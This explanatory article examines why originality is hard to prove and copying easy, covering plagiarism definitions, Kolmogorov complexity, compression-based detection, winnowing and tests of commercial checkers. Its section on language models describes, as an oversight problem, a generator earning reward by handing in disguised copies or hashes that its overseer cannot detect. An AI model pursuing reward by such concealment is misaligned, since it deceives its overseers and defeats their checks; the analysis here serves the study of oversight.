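# Why proving a text or program is original is harder than writing it

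## What it means to call a text or program original

Originality checking means trying to determine whether a text, program or idea came from the person who presents it or from an earlier work, called the source. Teachers check essays, editors check manuscripts, and judges in copyright cases check the material the parties submit.

Take a small case. A student hands in a two-page essay and a sorting routine (a program that puts a list of numbers in order) and writes on the cover sheet "this is my own work". A checker has to confirm that sentence. The essay offers several hundred words to go on, the routine only four lines:

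```
for i in 1..n:
  for j in 1..n:
    if A[i] < A[j]:
      swap(A[i], A[j])
```

Fung (2021) came upon the routine by accident and published it, with a proof that it works, in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?* The proof is useful because the comparison in the third line seems to point the wrong way. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, which is already in order, the program makes six swaps that first scramble the list and then restore it.

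Fung's *Addendum to "Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?"* lists where he had looked for earlier appearances of the algorithm: *The Art of Computer Programming* (the standard reference work on algorithms), Wikipedia, a few textbooks, and Google, with search terms such as "surprising sorting algorithm". He found none, but readers of the paper quickly found several on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub and elsewhere. Fung had considered searching Google for the code itself but decided that nothing useful would come up. He writes that he had always assumed other people must have stumbled on the routine, but he "didn't know how to search for it".

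### Three claims behind "my own work"

Whether Fung's routine was his own work depends on what the phrase means, and people use it for at least three claims:

- Novelty: nothing in the public record already matches the work, whether or not the author knew of it.
- Originality: the author did not derive the work from an undisclosed source.
- Independence: the author had no access to the source.

"Undisclosed" matters in the definition of originality. An essay that quotes a historian and credits her draws on a source openly, and nobody objects.

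Fung's routine was not novel, but if his account is right, it was original, because he arrived at it without copying anyone. U.S. copyright law makes the same distinction. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with some minimal creativity. The Court gave the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original, though neither is novel. The House report on the copyright statute, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Week 1*, had also left novelty and ingenuity out of the standard of originality.

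Conversely, a copied work can be novel in the public record if its source was never published. Michael Dansinger of Tufts Medical Center submitted a paper to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which rejected it. According to Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice*, he later realised that the paper had appeared in another journal, and *Annals* recognised one of its own peer reviewers among the listed authors. In *Misuse of Received Manuscripts by Peer Reviewers*, the journal's editors, Taichman, Jackson and colleagues, describe it as the plagiarism of an entire research study. On the day the stolen version came out, a search of the published literature could not have found Dansinger's manuscript, because it was unpublished.

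Plagiarism can include copying from unpublished sources. The World Association of Medical Editors' definition, which appears in *Plagiarism: Why is it such a big issue for medical writers?*, covers unpublished as well as published ideas and words. The US Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct cases in federally funded health research, expressly includes ideas and methods that someone obtains while reviewing a manuscript or grant application. A checker who searches only published work is therefore testing for novelty and will miss copying from an unpublished source.

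A work can be independent of a source that its writer had access to. A student may own a textbook that makes the same argument as her essay, never open the chapter, and work the argument out alone. Her essay is original, but she cannot claim that she had no access to the textbook's argument. Most scholars are in her position, since they read widely in their field and still produce results that are new and their own.

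A text that is independent of one source may still be copied from another. Suppose the checker finds that the essay matches a textbook, and the student shows that she never had the book. She may have copied from a classmate who had it. Copying is ruled out only if she had no access to any version of the text, directly or through other people.

The earlier copies of Fung's routine were on public web pages that he could have opened at any time. A post about the same routine also appeared on Stack Overflow on almost the same day as his paper. In the addendum, he says that he had nothing to do with the post and that it may have been an enormous coincidence, and he mentions email receipts showing that he submitted the first version on the morning of 2 October 2021. The receipts are good evidence of the date, but they don't show what he or the writer of the post had read beforehand.

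### The levels at which copying happens

*On the Perception of Plagiarism in Academia* (2021) notes that no definition of academic plagiarism is universally accepted. It gives Teddi Fishman's definition, which has five elements: someone (1) uses words, ideas or work products (2) attributable to another identifiable person or source (3) without crediting that source (4) in a setting where original authorship is legitimately expected (5) in order to obtain some benefit, credit or gain. Because the source must be identifiable, the accuser has to say where the material came from.

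Definitions of plagiarism also differ on what can be plagiarized. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Plagiarism*, lists ideas, processes, results and words. A guide from the Office of Research Integrity adds images, structure and design elements. Most of what can be taken from an essay or program falls into four levels.

- Wording. The copier takes sentences or lines of code as they stand, or nearly so.
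- Structure. The copier keeps the order of the points, or the way the program divides into parts, and replaces the words. In the sorting routine this could mean renaming `A` to `numbers` and `i` to `first`.
- Program behaviour. The copier writes different code that carries out the same steps on the same input.
- Idea. The copier takes the thesis of the essay, or the insight that makes the program work, and builds everything else afresh.

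Similarity in code doesn't guarantee similarity in results, or the reverse. In *Why everybody misremembered bubble sort??*, a companion page to his paper, Fung complains that readers kept identifying his routine with older ones because the code looked alike. He shows why this is a mistake with two variants of the routine. Changing the `<` in the third line to `>` makes it sort from largest to smallest. If the second loop then also starts at `i+1` instead of 1, it sorts from smallest to largest. These two variants differ only in one loop boundary, so a comparison of wording would treat them as near-copies, yet they produce opposite results. Comparing results can also mislead, because every correct sorting program returns the same sorted list, so two students' programs may agree on the output and have nothing else in common. A checker can learn more from the intermediate steps, since few sorting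 methods scramble a list that is already in order before sorting it.

Copyright law and research rules differ on which levels count. The copyright statute in Open Casebook does not protect any idea, procedure, process or method of operation, so a person who takes an idea without credit can commit plagiarism under the research rules without infringing anyone's copyright. The *Feist* case shows that even copying text does not always infringe copyright. Feist, a publisher of telephone directories, used listings from a rival, Rural, without permission. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. Feist still won, because the U.S. Supreme Court found nothing original in Rural's alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers. The research rules also permit some copying, since the Code of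 Federal Regulations does not treat limited use of near-identical phrases for a commonly used method as plagiarism.

### What a checker compares, and how it goes wrong

A human or automatic checker compares the work against a corpus, which is a collection of documents or programs. The corpus's coverage is the share of all possible sources that it contains. Nobody knows this share exactly, because the possible sources include private manuscripts, deleted web pages and other students' homework. A corpus can also miss obscure publications. *Gnome Sort*, a page by the computer scientist Grune, presents a short sorting method and notes that Hamid Sarbazi-Azad had described the same algorithm earlier, under a title that called it new. That description appeared in the 2 October 2000 newsletter of the University of Glasgow's computing department, which few corpora would hold.

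One basic way for automatic checkers to compare two passages is to count the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the mat". A text of m words contains m − n + 1 n-grams. If two documents share many long n-grams, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third. Small edits can remove most of the matches. If "sat" is changed to "slept" in the example, only "on the mat" still matches.

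Embeddings make it possible to compare passages by meaning instead of exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model computes for a passage. The model is trained to give passages of similar meaning lists that are close together. "The cat slept on the rug" would be close to the sentence about the mat, but so would an independent description of another sleeping cat. Closeness in meaning is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a long run of identical words.

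A checker can make a miss, by passing a copied work as original, or a false alarm, by flagging an original work as copied. Copied work got through at the journal *Genetics in Medicine*, whose policy from 2012 was to run matching software on every manuscript just before acceptance. *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts* (2016) reports a later, more systematic examination that found unacceptable plagiarism in nine manuscripts the journal had accepted and published. Not all nine were failures of the software, because in four of them the editors had noticed overlap with the authors' own earlier papers and had asked for a rewrite.

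In a hypothetical example of how coverage and the two errors combine, 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and 50 of the essays are copied. The corpus covers 80 per cent of the possible sources, the copiers draw on all sources evenly, and the checker recognises every source in the corpus. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the original essays.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied essays | 40 | 10 | 50 |
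| Original essays | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Nearly a third of the flagged essays are not copied, and ten of the 941 that passed are. A pass lowers the chance that an essay is copied from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. That estimate depends on the 80 per cent detection rate, which in practice the checker would have to guess.

Whether a checker's result is an error also depends on the claim being tested. Flagging the second of the two identical poems is correct in a test for novelty but a false positive in a test for copying.

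### When the author is a language model

Now suppose that a language model, not the student, wrote the essay. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers gather an enormous corpus of web pages, books, articles and code, and split it into tokens. The model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, possibly many billions of them. During training, the model processes a stretch of the corpus and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would give that token a higher probability.

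The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.10, the error is about 2.3. At 0.20, it would be about 1.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this error across the whole corpus until the forecasts are good. To write an essay, the model picks a token according to its forecast, adds it to the text, and forecasts again.

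A language model writes by prediction, without looking anything up in its training corpus. Every training document adjusted the same parameters, and the training procedure does not record which document caused which change. The output can therefore draw on documents that the model cannot identify. If a user asks for its sources, the model predicts the answer in the same way, so a plausible title is not a record of where a sentence came from. Systems that search the web as they write are a partial exception, because their operators can log the pages the system opened. The log does not cover what the model absorbed in training, including some passages it memorised closely enough to reproduce.

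A model has had access to every document in its training corpus, so nobody can claim that its output is independent of any of them. The output can still be novel or original, but showing either requires other evidence.

The generator is the person or system that produces the work, and the overseer is the person or system that judges it. When an AI system learns from the overseer's judgement, that judgement sets the reward, a number that the training procedure uses to make similar output more or less likely.

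If an overseer rewards a generator for original work but cannot recognise a copy, a well-disguised copy earns the same reward as an original, and training makes further copying more likely. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates an example of this problem from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which an agent with access to a library must write an original analysis without plagiarising anything in it.

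## Why copying can be proved and originality usually cannot

Suppose a classmate wrote the student's essay. To prove it, the teacher needs the classmate's version and a list of the changes that turn it into the student's, such as "swap the second and third paragraphs and replace these 40 words". Anyone can then make those changes and check that the result is the student's essay.

Write y for the work, s for a possible source, and t for a transformation, meaning any procedure that turns one text into another. The two claims then have different logical forms:

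- Copied: there is a source s and a transformation t such that t(s) = y.
- Original: for every source s and every transformation t, t(s) ≠ y.

Finding one copied source is enough to prove copying. A claim of originality covers every possible source and every way of disguising a copy, so it remains unproven even after a thousand failed searches.

The definition of copying also has to require that the transformation be short compared with the work, so that most of the content comes from the source. Otherwise a transformation could ignore the source and print the essay, and every work would count as a copy of every other. Even with this requirement, a match doesn't show who copied from whom, or whether anyone copied at all. The two poets in the *Feist* judgment would match perfectly without any copying. In practice, though, a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*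 (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) cites *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 copyright case in which Judge Frank wrote that similarities could be striking enough to show access to the source without other evidence.

Some famous mathematical claims have the same form as the claim that a text is original. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls such statements "refutable by finite means". A program can test one even number after another and stop at the first counterexample, but if the conjecture is true, the program runs forever. A search for sources likewise stops if it finds a match and otherwise has no natural end. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, which also has this form, with an argument that covers all the numbers at once. A similar proof that an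 essay is original would need some property of the essay that excludes every possible source, and essays hardly ever have one.

A writer can produce a new sentence without searching existing texts. Suppose ten words would fit plausibly at each step of a sentence. A 20-word sentence is then one of 10²⁰ possibilities, and the writer reaches it in 20 choices. If a library already holds a billion of those sentences, a writer who chooses at random has a one in a hundred billion chance of repeating one. Real writers use stock phrases, so they repeat existing sentences more often than that.

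The same multiplication helps the copier. If each of the 20 words has two usable synonyms, one source sentence can be written in 3²⁰ ways, about 3.5 billion, without changing the word order. The checker has to recognise whichever version the copier chose, for every sentence in the library.

### The exact version: Kolmogorov complexity

Algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science, makes this asymmetry precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text y, written K(y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y. Bédard also defines a conditional form:

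```
K(y|D) = the smallest |p| such that U(p, D) = y
```

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. D is extra material, such as a whole library, that the program can read without adding to its length. Choosing a different U changes the result by at most a constant.

If y is a 300-word passage from the library with five words changed, a short program can print it by opening a certain document, copying 300 words from a certain position, and changing five of them. Pointing to one document in a billion takes only 30 bits. The whole program might take a few hundred bits, whereas one that printed the passage without using the library would need several thousand. Copying therefore makes K(y|D) far lower than K(y). Someone can show that K(y|D) is low by presenting a short program and running it, but showing that it is high requires ruling out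 every shorter program.

Most strings of bits have no short program that prints them, which we can prove by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So at least 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ + 1 strings need a program of n − c bits or more. With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Bédard notes that the count still holds even when the programs can read any amount of extra material. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times will therefore almost certainly get a string that no existing library helps describe.

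But no program can compute K for every string. Bédard proves this by supposing that one could. Then, for any large number B, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity is above B. This second program consists of fixed instructions plus the number B, which takes about 2 log₂ B bits to write down. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and B is a million, then a program of about 10,040 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

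In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin applied the same trick to mathematical proof. A formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, has axioms and rules from which a computer can list all the theorems. A program can search this list for a theorem of the form "K(x) > c", where x is a particular string, and print x if it finds one. If c is larger than the length of this program, the program would then have printed a string that provably has no program that short. That cannot happen if all the theorems are true, so the list contains no such theorem. For every theory of this kind, there is therefore a constant c such that the theory cannot prove K(x) > c for any particular string x, although the inequality is true for all but finitely many strings. The argument also works for K(y|D), because the program can read D.

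*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts the constant at no more than about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language. If you toss a coin a million times, the resulting sequence will almost certainly have a complexity above 100,000, but nobody can prove in arithmetic or set theory that this particular sequence does.

Chaitin took his theorem to mean that a theory cannot prove a string to be more complex than the theory itself. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Raatikainen's objection that the constant in the theorem depends heavily on the programming language. For any given theory, one can choose a language in which the constant is zero. The theorem still holds, but the figure of 100,000 is partly a result of the language chosen.

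### What carries over to essays and programs

Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out a proof for the student's essay. Six hundred words are about 3,600 characters, or 29,000 bits at eight bits a character, so the essay's complexity is far below 100,000 bits. A proof would still be hard in practice, because it would have to deal with every shorter program, including those that run for centuries before they print anything.

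The counting argument doesn't transfer either, because it concerns strings picked uniformly at random from all possible strings, and English prose isn't picked that way. An honest essay on the causes of the First World War shares facts, phrases and arguments with thousands of others, so a library makes it easier to describe even if the student never opened a book. But the published literature would have been no special help in describing Dansinger's stolen manuscript. Originality depends on what the author actually used, whereas K(y|D) measures only how much D would help to produce the work.

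The difference between showing one short description and ruling out all of them does carry over. Practical methods replace the length of the shortest program with the length a particular compressor can achieve. *Calculating Originality of LLM Assisted Source Code* (2023) describes one such method, normalized compression distance, which uses ordinary compression software such as gzip to estimate how much two files have in common.

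*Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the compressor. The model computes a probability for each token of a suspicious document, once with a candidate source as context and once without it. The negative logarithms of the probabilities are summed for each run to give a code length. If the source makes the code much shorter, the document probably draws on it. On 6,791 pairs of scientific documents from a plagiarism-detection benchmark, one configuration of the method caught 97 per cent of the pairs with reuse but also flagged about 20 per cent of the pairs without it.

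A shared topic can also shorten the code. Guo and colleagues tested pairs of news articles on the same event, treating the articles in each pair as independent. Using the average gain per token, they flagged 63 per cent of the pairs. A classifier they trained on the whole distribution of gains flagged only 0.125 per cent. They caution that a gain alone does not establish where a text came from.

Such a method gives even weaker evidence when it finds no copying. The code length that a compressor or model reaches is only an upper bound on the complexity, so if a candidate source fails to shorten the code, a better model might still find a connection. Programs pose a further obstacle because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

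### A disguise that nobody can undo

The Arbital wiki page *Informed oversight* gives an extreme example from cryptography. It uses a one-way function, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit string called its hash. Computing the hash is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the hash.

In the example, a generator hands in a string and an overseer sets the reward. The overseer wants a string that is not the hash of any short string beginning with 111. An honest generator tosses a coin 256 times and hands in the result. A dishonest one picks a short string beginning with 111 and hands in its hash. The overseer cannot tell the two strings apart, even if it is smarter than the generator, so it has to give both the same reward.

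Suppose that "short" means x has at most 128 bits. There are then about 2¹²⁹ forbidden inputs, and the probability that an honestly chosen string happens to match the hash of one of them is about 2⁻¹²⁷. The generator can therefore, with no effort, produce a string that is almost certainly good. An overseer who tested a billion billion inputs per second would need about 20 trillion years to try them all.

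If the overseer instead wants strings that *are* hashes of this form, checking is easy because the generator can hand over x with its string and the overseer can confirm it by computing one hash. A commenter on the page applies the same reasoning to Sudoku, where the generator submits part of a solved puzzle and can justify it by revealing the rest. When the hashes are forbidden, the commenter points out, a short proof can show that a string is bad but never that it is good. The dishonest generator has such a proof, x, but no reason to reveal it.

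The page describes two remedies. The overseer could inspect the generator's reasoning, but it would have to understand how the generator works. It could also reward the generator for producing its string by a provably random procedure. That helps with random strings but not with most other tasks, such as writing a good essay, which can't be done at random.

A paraphrase hides its source much less well than a hash does, because it has to keep the source's meaning to be useful, and a checker can look for that meaning. So the hash example implies only that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee catching a copied essay, not that overseers will miss every one. Christiano's library example has the same structure, with books as the forbidden inputs.

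### Comparing a work with one known source

In a copyright case, the plaintiff names the source, so the court doesn't have to consider every other possible source. It still has to decide whether the two works are "substantially similar", a standard that many judges and scholars have called unclear. Scheffler and colleagues propose using description length to measure substantial similarity.

Let x be the plaintiff's work and y the disputed one. Both parties first agree on a background, which contains the relevant facts, the parts of both works that copyright doesn't protect, and any other works that matter. The plaintiff then submits a program P that produces y from the background and x. The defendant submits a program R that produces y from the background alone. The cost of a program is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, and the measure is a difference of costs:

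```
derivation similarity = cost(R) − cost(P)
```

If R scores 9,000 bits and P scores 500, access to x saved 8,500 bits, and y looks like a copy. If x doesn't help produce y, the difference is close to zero. The score includes a penalty for running time because otherwise a program could save a few bits by trying every possible text until one matched a published hash of x.

Finding the simplest possible P and R would take an impossibly long search, so Scheffler and colleagues recommend that courts compare the programs the parties actually submit. The defendant presents a simple way to produce y without x, instead of having to show that x is useless to every conceivable program. The plaintiff, who has a strong incentive to look, then tries to find a much simpler way that uses x.

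Scheffler and colleagues apply the measure to past cases and reach the same outcomes as the courts. In *Feist*, Rural's listings belong to the background. Both programs need the same long list of which entries to print, so access to x gives no advantage. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), about 30 per cent of Altai's program originally came from a competitor's code, and Altai had programmers who were new to the project rewrite it. The court found no similarity in the new version after setting aside what the operating system required, and the measure is again about the same with and without x. However, nobody wrote the programs that the measure compares and measured them, and the analysis partly assumes the similarity that a court would want to determine.

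The measure also depends on the background material being chosen honestly. A defendant could ask to include two random-looking strings that add up to y, which would reduce R's score to almost zero. Scheffler and colleagues rely on the other side to object. The difference between the two scores also becomes unreliable when both are very large.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would compare the defendant's work with only one other work, x. The two poets would get the highest possible score, and a score of zero would show only that the defendant had not copied x.

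### When absence can be proved

A checker can prove absence if it limits both the sources and the transformations it considers. For example, it might check only whether an exact string appears in a fixed corpus. If the entries are sorted, it only needs to look where the string would be. In the list 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13, 14, the numbers 7 and 9 are adjacent, so 8 is not in the list.

With a Merkle tree, a person can verify that an entry is in a corpus without having the corpus. The corpus owner hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. Any change to an entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the corpus, the owner supplies the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a billion entries the tree has 30 levels, so each proof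 takes about 30 hashes.

*Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) explains that a proof of absence consists of two paths, one for each neighbour. The paths can share hashes, so a proof for a billion entries needs between 29 and 58 of them, or less than two kilobytes with SHA-256. Suppose the corpus is a list of a billion eight-word sequences. A 600-word essay contains 593 such sequences, and the owner could use about 1.1 megabytes of hashes to prove that none of them is in the corpus.

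The proof is sound only if the owner put the entries in order. A dishonest owner could leave 7 and 9 side by side, hide 8 elsewhere in the tree, and prove to one person that 8 is present and to another that it is absent. One remedy is to store at each branching point the smallest and largest entries below it, so the verifier can check the order along the path. Another is a sparse Merkle tree, which reserves a place for every possible hash and leaves most places empty. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016), in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees*, report that their design can generate proofs of presence or absence in under 4 milliseconds.

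These proofs cover only exact matches in one corpus. The owner could extend them a little, for instance by converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation before hashing, but nobody can extend them to cover every paraphrase. A copier who changes one word in every run of eight will pass all 593 tests.

### How much a clean search is worth

In most cases, then, a clean result is only evidence of originality, and we can weigh it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an essay is a disguised copy. Her software's corpus covers 60 per cent of the possible sources. The software recognises 70 per cent of disguised copies whose source is in the corpus, and it never flags an original essay.

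The software catches a copied essay with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and so misses it with a probability of 0.58. After a clean result, the probability that the essay is copied is

```
(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.058 / 0.958 ≈ 0.06
```

The search found no match, which lowered the probability of copying from 10 per cent to about 6. A match would have raised it to 100 per cent, because this imaginary software never gives false alarms.

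Better software helps, but slowly:

| Coverage | Recognition of disguised copies | Chance of copying after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 100% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 70% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.1% |

Repeating the same search adds no evidence, because the corpus still lacks the same sources. The calculation also assumes that copiers draw evenly on all sources. If they know what is in the corpus, they can copy only from the 40 per cent of sources outside it, and a clean result then leaves the probability of copying at 10 per cent.

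## How plagiarism checkers search for matching text

In the last calculation, the teacher knew her software's coverage and how often it recognised a disguised copy. Real checkers don't come with either figure. Following the student's essay through a checker shows where misses and false alarms come from.

A plagiarism checker looks for passages that an essay shares with other documents. It can't read billions of pages for every essay, so it relies on an index built beforehand, which lists short pieces of text and where they occur, much like the index of a book. The checker cuts the essay into the same kind of pieces and looks them up.

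### Cutting the text into pieces

Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe a method that MOSS, a widely used service for checking programming assignments, employs. They illustrate it with a line from a song, "A do run run run, a do run run". The program first normalises the text, which means removing differences that shouldn't affect the comparison, such as spaces, punctuation and capital letters. That leaves 21 letters:

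```
adorunrunrunadorunrun
```

It then cuts the line into 17 overlapping n-grams, which here are runs of five letters rather than words: "adoru", "dorun", "orunr" and so on.

Next, the program converts each 5-gram into a number, its hash. Unlike SHA-256, this hash doesn't have to be hard to reverse, only quick to compute. One way is to number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and treat the 5-gram as a five-digit number. In base 10, "adoru" (1, 4, 15, 18, 21) becomes

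```
1 × 10,000 + 4 × 1,000 + 15 × 100 + 18 × 10 + 21 = 15,701
```

For the next 5-gram, "dorun", the program subtracts the 10,000 that came from the "a", multiplies the rest by 10 and adds 14 for the new "n", which gives 57,024. Each step takes the same few operations however long the pieces are. Real systems use a larger base and much longer hashes, so two different pieces almost never get the same number.

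### Winnowing

A text has nearly as many 5-grams as letters, so an index of all the hashes would be larger than the documents. The program therefore keeps only a few hashes from each document, called its fingerprints. It can't keep every tenth hash, because adding a single letter at the start of a copy would shift every position by one, and the copy would share no fingerprints with the source. An older rule keeps every hash that is divisible by some fixed number. This selects the same hashes from a passage wherever it appears, but it can leave long stretches of text without a fingerprint.

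Winnowing avoids such gaps. The program slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, it keeps the one further to the right. For the song, Schleimer and colleagues use these made-up hashes:

```
1st to 9th:     77 74 42 17 98 50 17 98 8
10th to 17th:   88 67 39 77 74 42 17 98
```

With a window of four hashes, the first window is 77, 74, 42, 17, so the program keeps 17. The next two windows contain the same 17 and add nothing. The fourth is 17, 98, 50, 17, and the program keeps the 17 on the right. All 14 windows together yield five fingerprints:

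| Windows | Hash kept | Its place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 17 | 4th |
| 4 and 5 | 17 | 7th |
| 6 to 9 | 8 | 9th |
| 10 to 12 | 39 | 12th |
| 13 and 14 | 17 | 16th |

Suppose another text contains only "Run, run, run!". After normalisation it is "runrunrun", with the hashes 17, 98, 50, 17, 98. The program selects the second 17 from both windows, and 17 is also a fingerprint of the song, so it finds the match. If the program had kept only hashes divisible by four, it would have kept 8 and 88 from the song and nothing from the other text, so it would have missed the match.

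The program always finds a match of at least a certain length. If each piece is k letters long and each window holds w hashes, a shared run of w + k − 1 letters contains w consecutive pieces, which fill a whole window. The program's choice of hash depends only on what is in the window, so it picks the same hash in both documents. In the example, it finds every shared run of 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 letters or more. It ignores runs shorter than five letters and may miss runs of five to seven.

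If the hashes are random, the expected share chosen as fingerprints is 2/(w + 1). Two neighbouring windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is either the first hash, which is not in the second window, or the last, which is not in the first. Schleimer and colleagues prove that no method that chooses a hash from each window by its contents alone can reduce this share below 1.5/(w + 1).

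A test of winnowing on 500,000 web pages used pieces of 50 characters and a window of 100 hashes. These settings guarantee that the program finds any shared run of 149 characters, or about 30 words. It kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or 2 per cent, as the formula predicts. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 gave about as many fingerprints but left one stretch of 29,983 characters without any. Someone could have copied thousands of words from that stretch, and the copy would have shared no fingerprints with the page.

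### From matching pieces to a report

For each fingerprint, the index lists the documents that contain it and its position in each. The program looks up all the essay's fingerprints and ranks the documents by number of hits. If two neighbouring fingerprints in the essay match two neighbouring ones in a source, the program joins them into one longer passage. The joined passage usually misses a few characters at either end, so Schleimer and colleagues suggest a slower, exact comparison once the program has found a suspicious pair of documents. A teacher can also enter text that every student is expected to repeat, such as the essay question, and the program discards matches with it.

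Winnowing is guaranteed to detect any shared run of text of at least a set length. If the program works correctly and finds no match, this proves that the normalised essay shares no run of that length with any document in the index.

### What the indexes hold and what they lack

Vendors' descriptions of their indexes vary widely. Foltynek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) collected them for 15 checkers in *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*. Turnitin, the best known, said that it crawls the web itself and archives every page it indexes, so it may still hold pages that their owners have deleted. It also compares essays with published academic articles and with every assignment submitted to it. At the time, 15,000 institutions in 150 countries used it. PlagAware promised a comparison with 10 billion online documents.

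Several vendors rely on other companies' search engines. Copyscape uses Google, while Docoloc, PlagScan and PlagiarismCheck.org use Microsoft's Bing. PlagScan also searches academic articles and documents from its customers. If a page is missing from Bing, all three Bing-based checkers may miss it, so clean results from all of them are weaker evidence of originality than three independent searches would provide. The same caution applies to products from one company. *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?*, a review of 241 journals' websites, notes that the company Turnitin sells Crossref Similarity Check to publishers, iThenticate to authors and its Turnitin product to universities.

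Even public documents can be missing from a checker's index. Foltynek and colleagues tested 15 checkers on a 2010 Czech student thesis that anyone could read on a university website, and only StrikePlagiarism.com found it. Only Urkund found an open-access book in Turkish, and even a checker made for Turkish universities missed it. None found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal.

A checker's access to paywalled books and articles depends on contracts with publishers. One vendor complained to Foltynek and colleagues that Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases gave it an unfair advantage. The researchers agreed and left restricted documents out of their test, so the results don't show how well any checker covers paywalled work. They cite a 2008 study by Chaudhuri of 50 plagiarised papers, in which the one checker tested could not match papers from subscription databases.

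Paper-only books, private archives and unpublished manuscripts like Dansinger's are normally not in any index unless somebody has uploaded a copy.

### How much copied text the checkers find

The test by Foltynek and colleagues remains useful because of its size and design, although most of it took place between November 2018 and May 2019. They invited 63 vendors, and 15 checkers completed the test. The test documents were in eight languages. Most of the documents drawn from a single source were one-third exact copy, one-third copy with some words replaced by synonyms, and one-third paraphrase. Other documents combined passages from five sources.

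Two or three team members read each report and scored it from 0 (at most one sentence found) to 5 (all or nearly all of the copied text found), instead of relying on the checkers' percentages. The vendors gave the team free access. Several of the researchers helped organise conferences that four of the vendors sponsored, though the researchers say this did not influence the work.

These are the average scores of four of the stronger checkers:

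| Checker | Exact copies from Wikipedia | Exact copies from all sources | Student theses, exact and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urkund | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Turnitin | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| StrikePlagiarism.com | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Unicheck | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The text in the first two columns is equally undisguised, so the lower scores in the second column probably reflect missing sources more than difficulty in recognising a copy. StrikePlagiarism.com's lead on theses may come from the single Czech thesis that only it found. Across all the documents, no checker reached the 3.75 points the team required to call it useful, and five counted as "partially useful".

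Scores also varied by language. The best average, counting both exact and reworded text, was 4.0 for the English documents but only 2.2 for the Czech ones.

Some checkers did better on documents with several sources. PlagAware, for example, averaged 2.3 points on single-source documents and 3.3 on multi-source ones. Foltynek and colleagues explain that a checker cannot find a match if the only source is missing from its index, but five sources give it five chances. If the index covers 60 per cent of sources, the checker has a 60 per cent chance of holding the source of an essay copied from one place. For an essay copied from five, its chance of holding at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent, although on average it holds only three. A student who copies from many places is therefore more likely to arouse suspicion, even if the report shows only part of what she copied.

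More recent tests are narrower. The 2026 thesis *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* includes a test of Turnitin and PlagScan that probably dates from around 2021. Turnitin reported an average match of 98.7 per cent for unaltered paragraphs from Wikipedia but only 5.4 per cent for unaltered paragraphs from student theses, apparently because it indexed few theses. A teacher who saw only the second figure would have had little reason to suspect that the whole text was copied. Both checkers found longer passages more often than shorter ones, as expected of a method that needs a minimum run of matching text.

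*Can AI Tools Reliably and Effectively Detect Plagiarism in Scientific Writing?* tested the chatbots ChatGPT and Google's Bard as plagiarism checkers in 2023, alongside the free checker SmallSEOTools. The researchers assembled six-paragraph papers from published dental articles and recorded the source of each paragraph, so they could count misses exactly. But they, too, chose only articles that anyone can read online.

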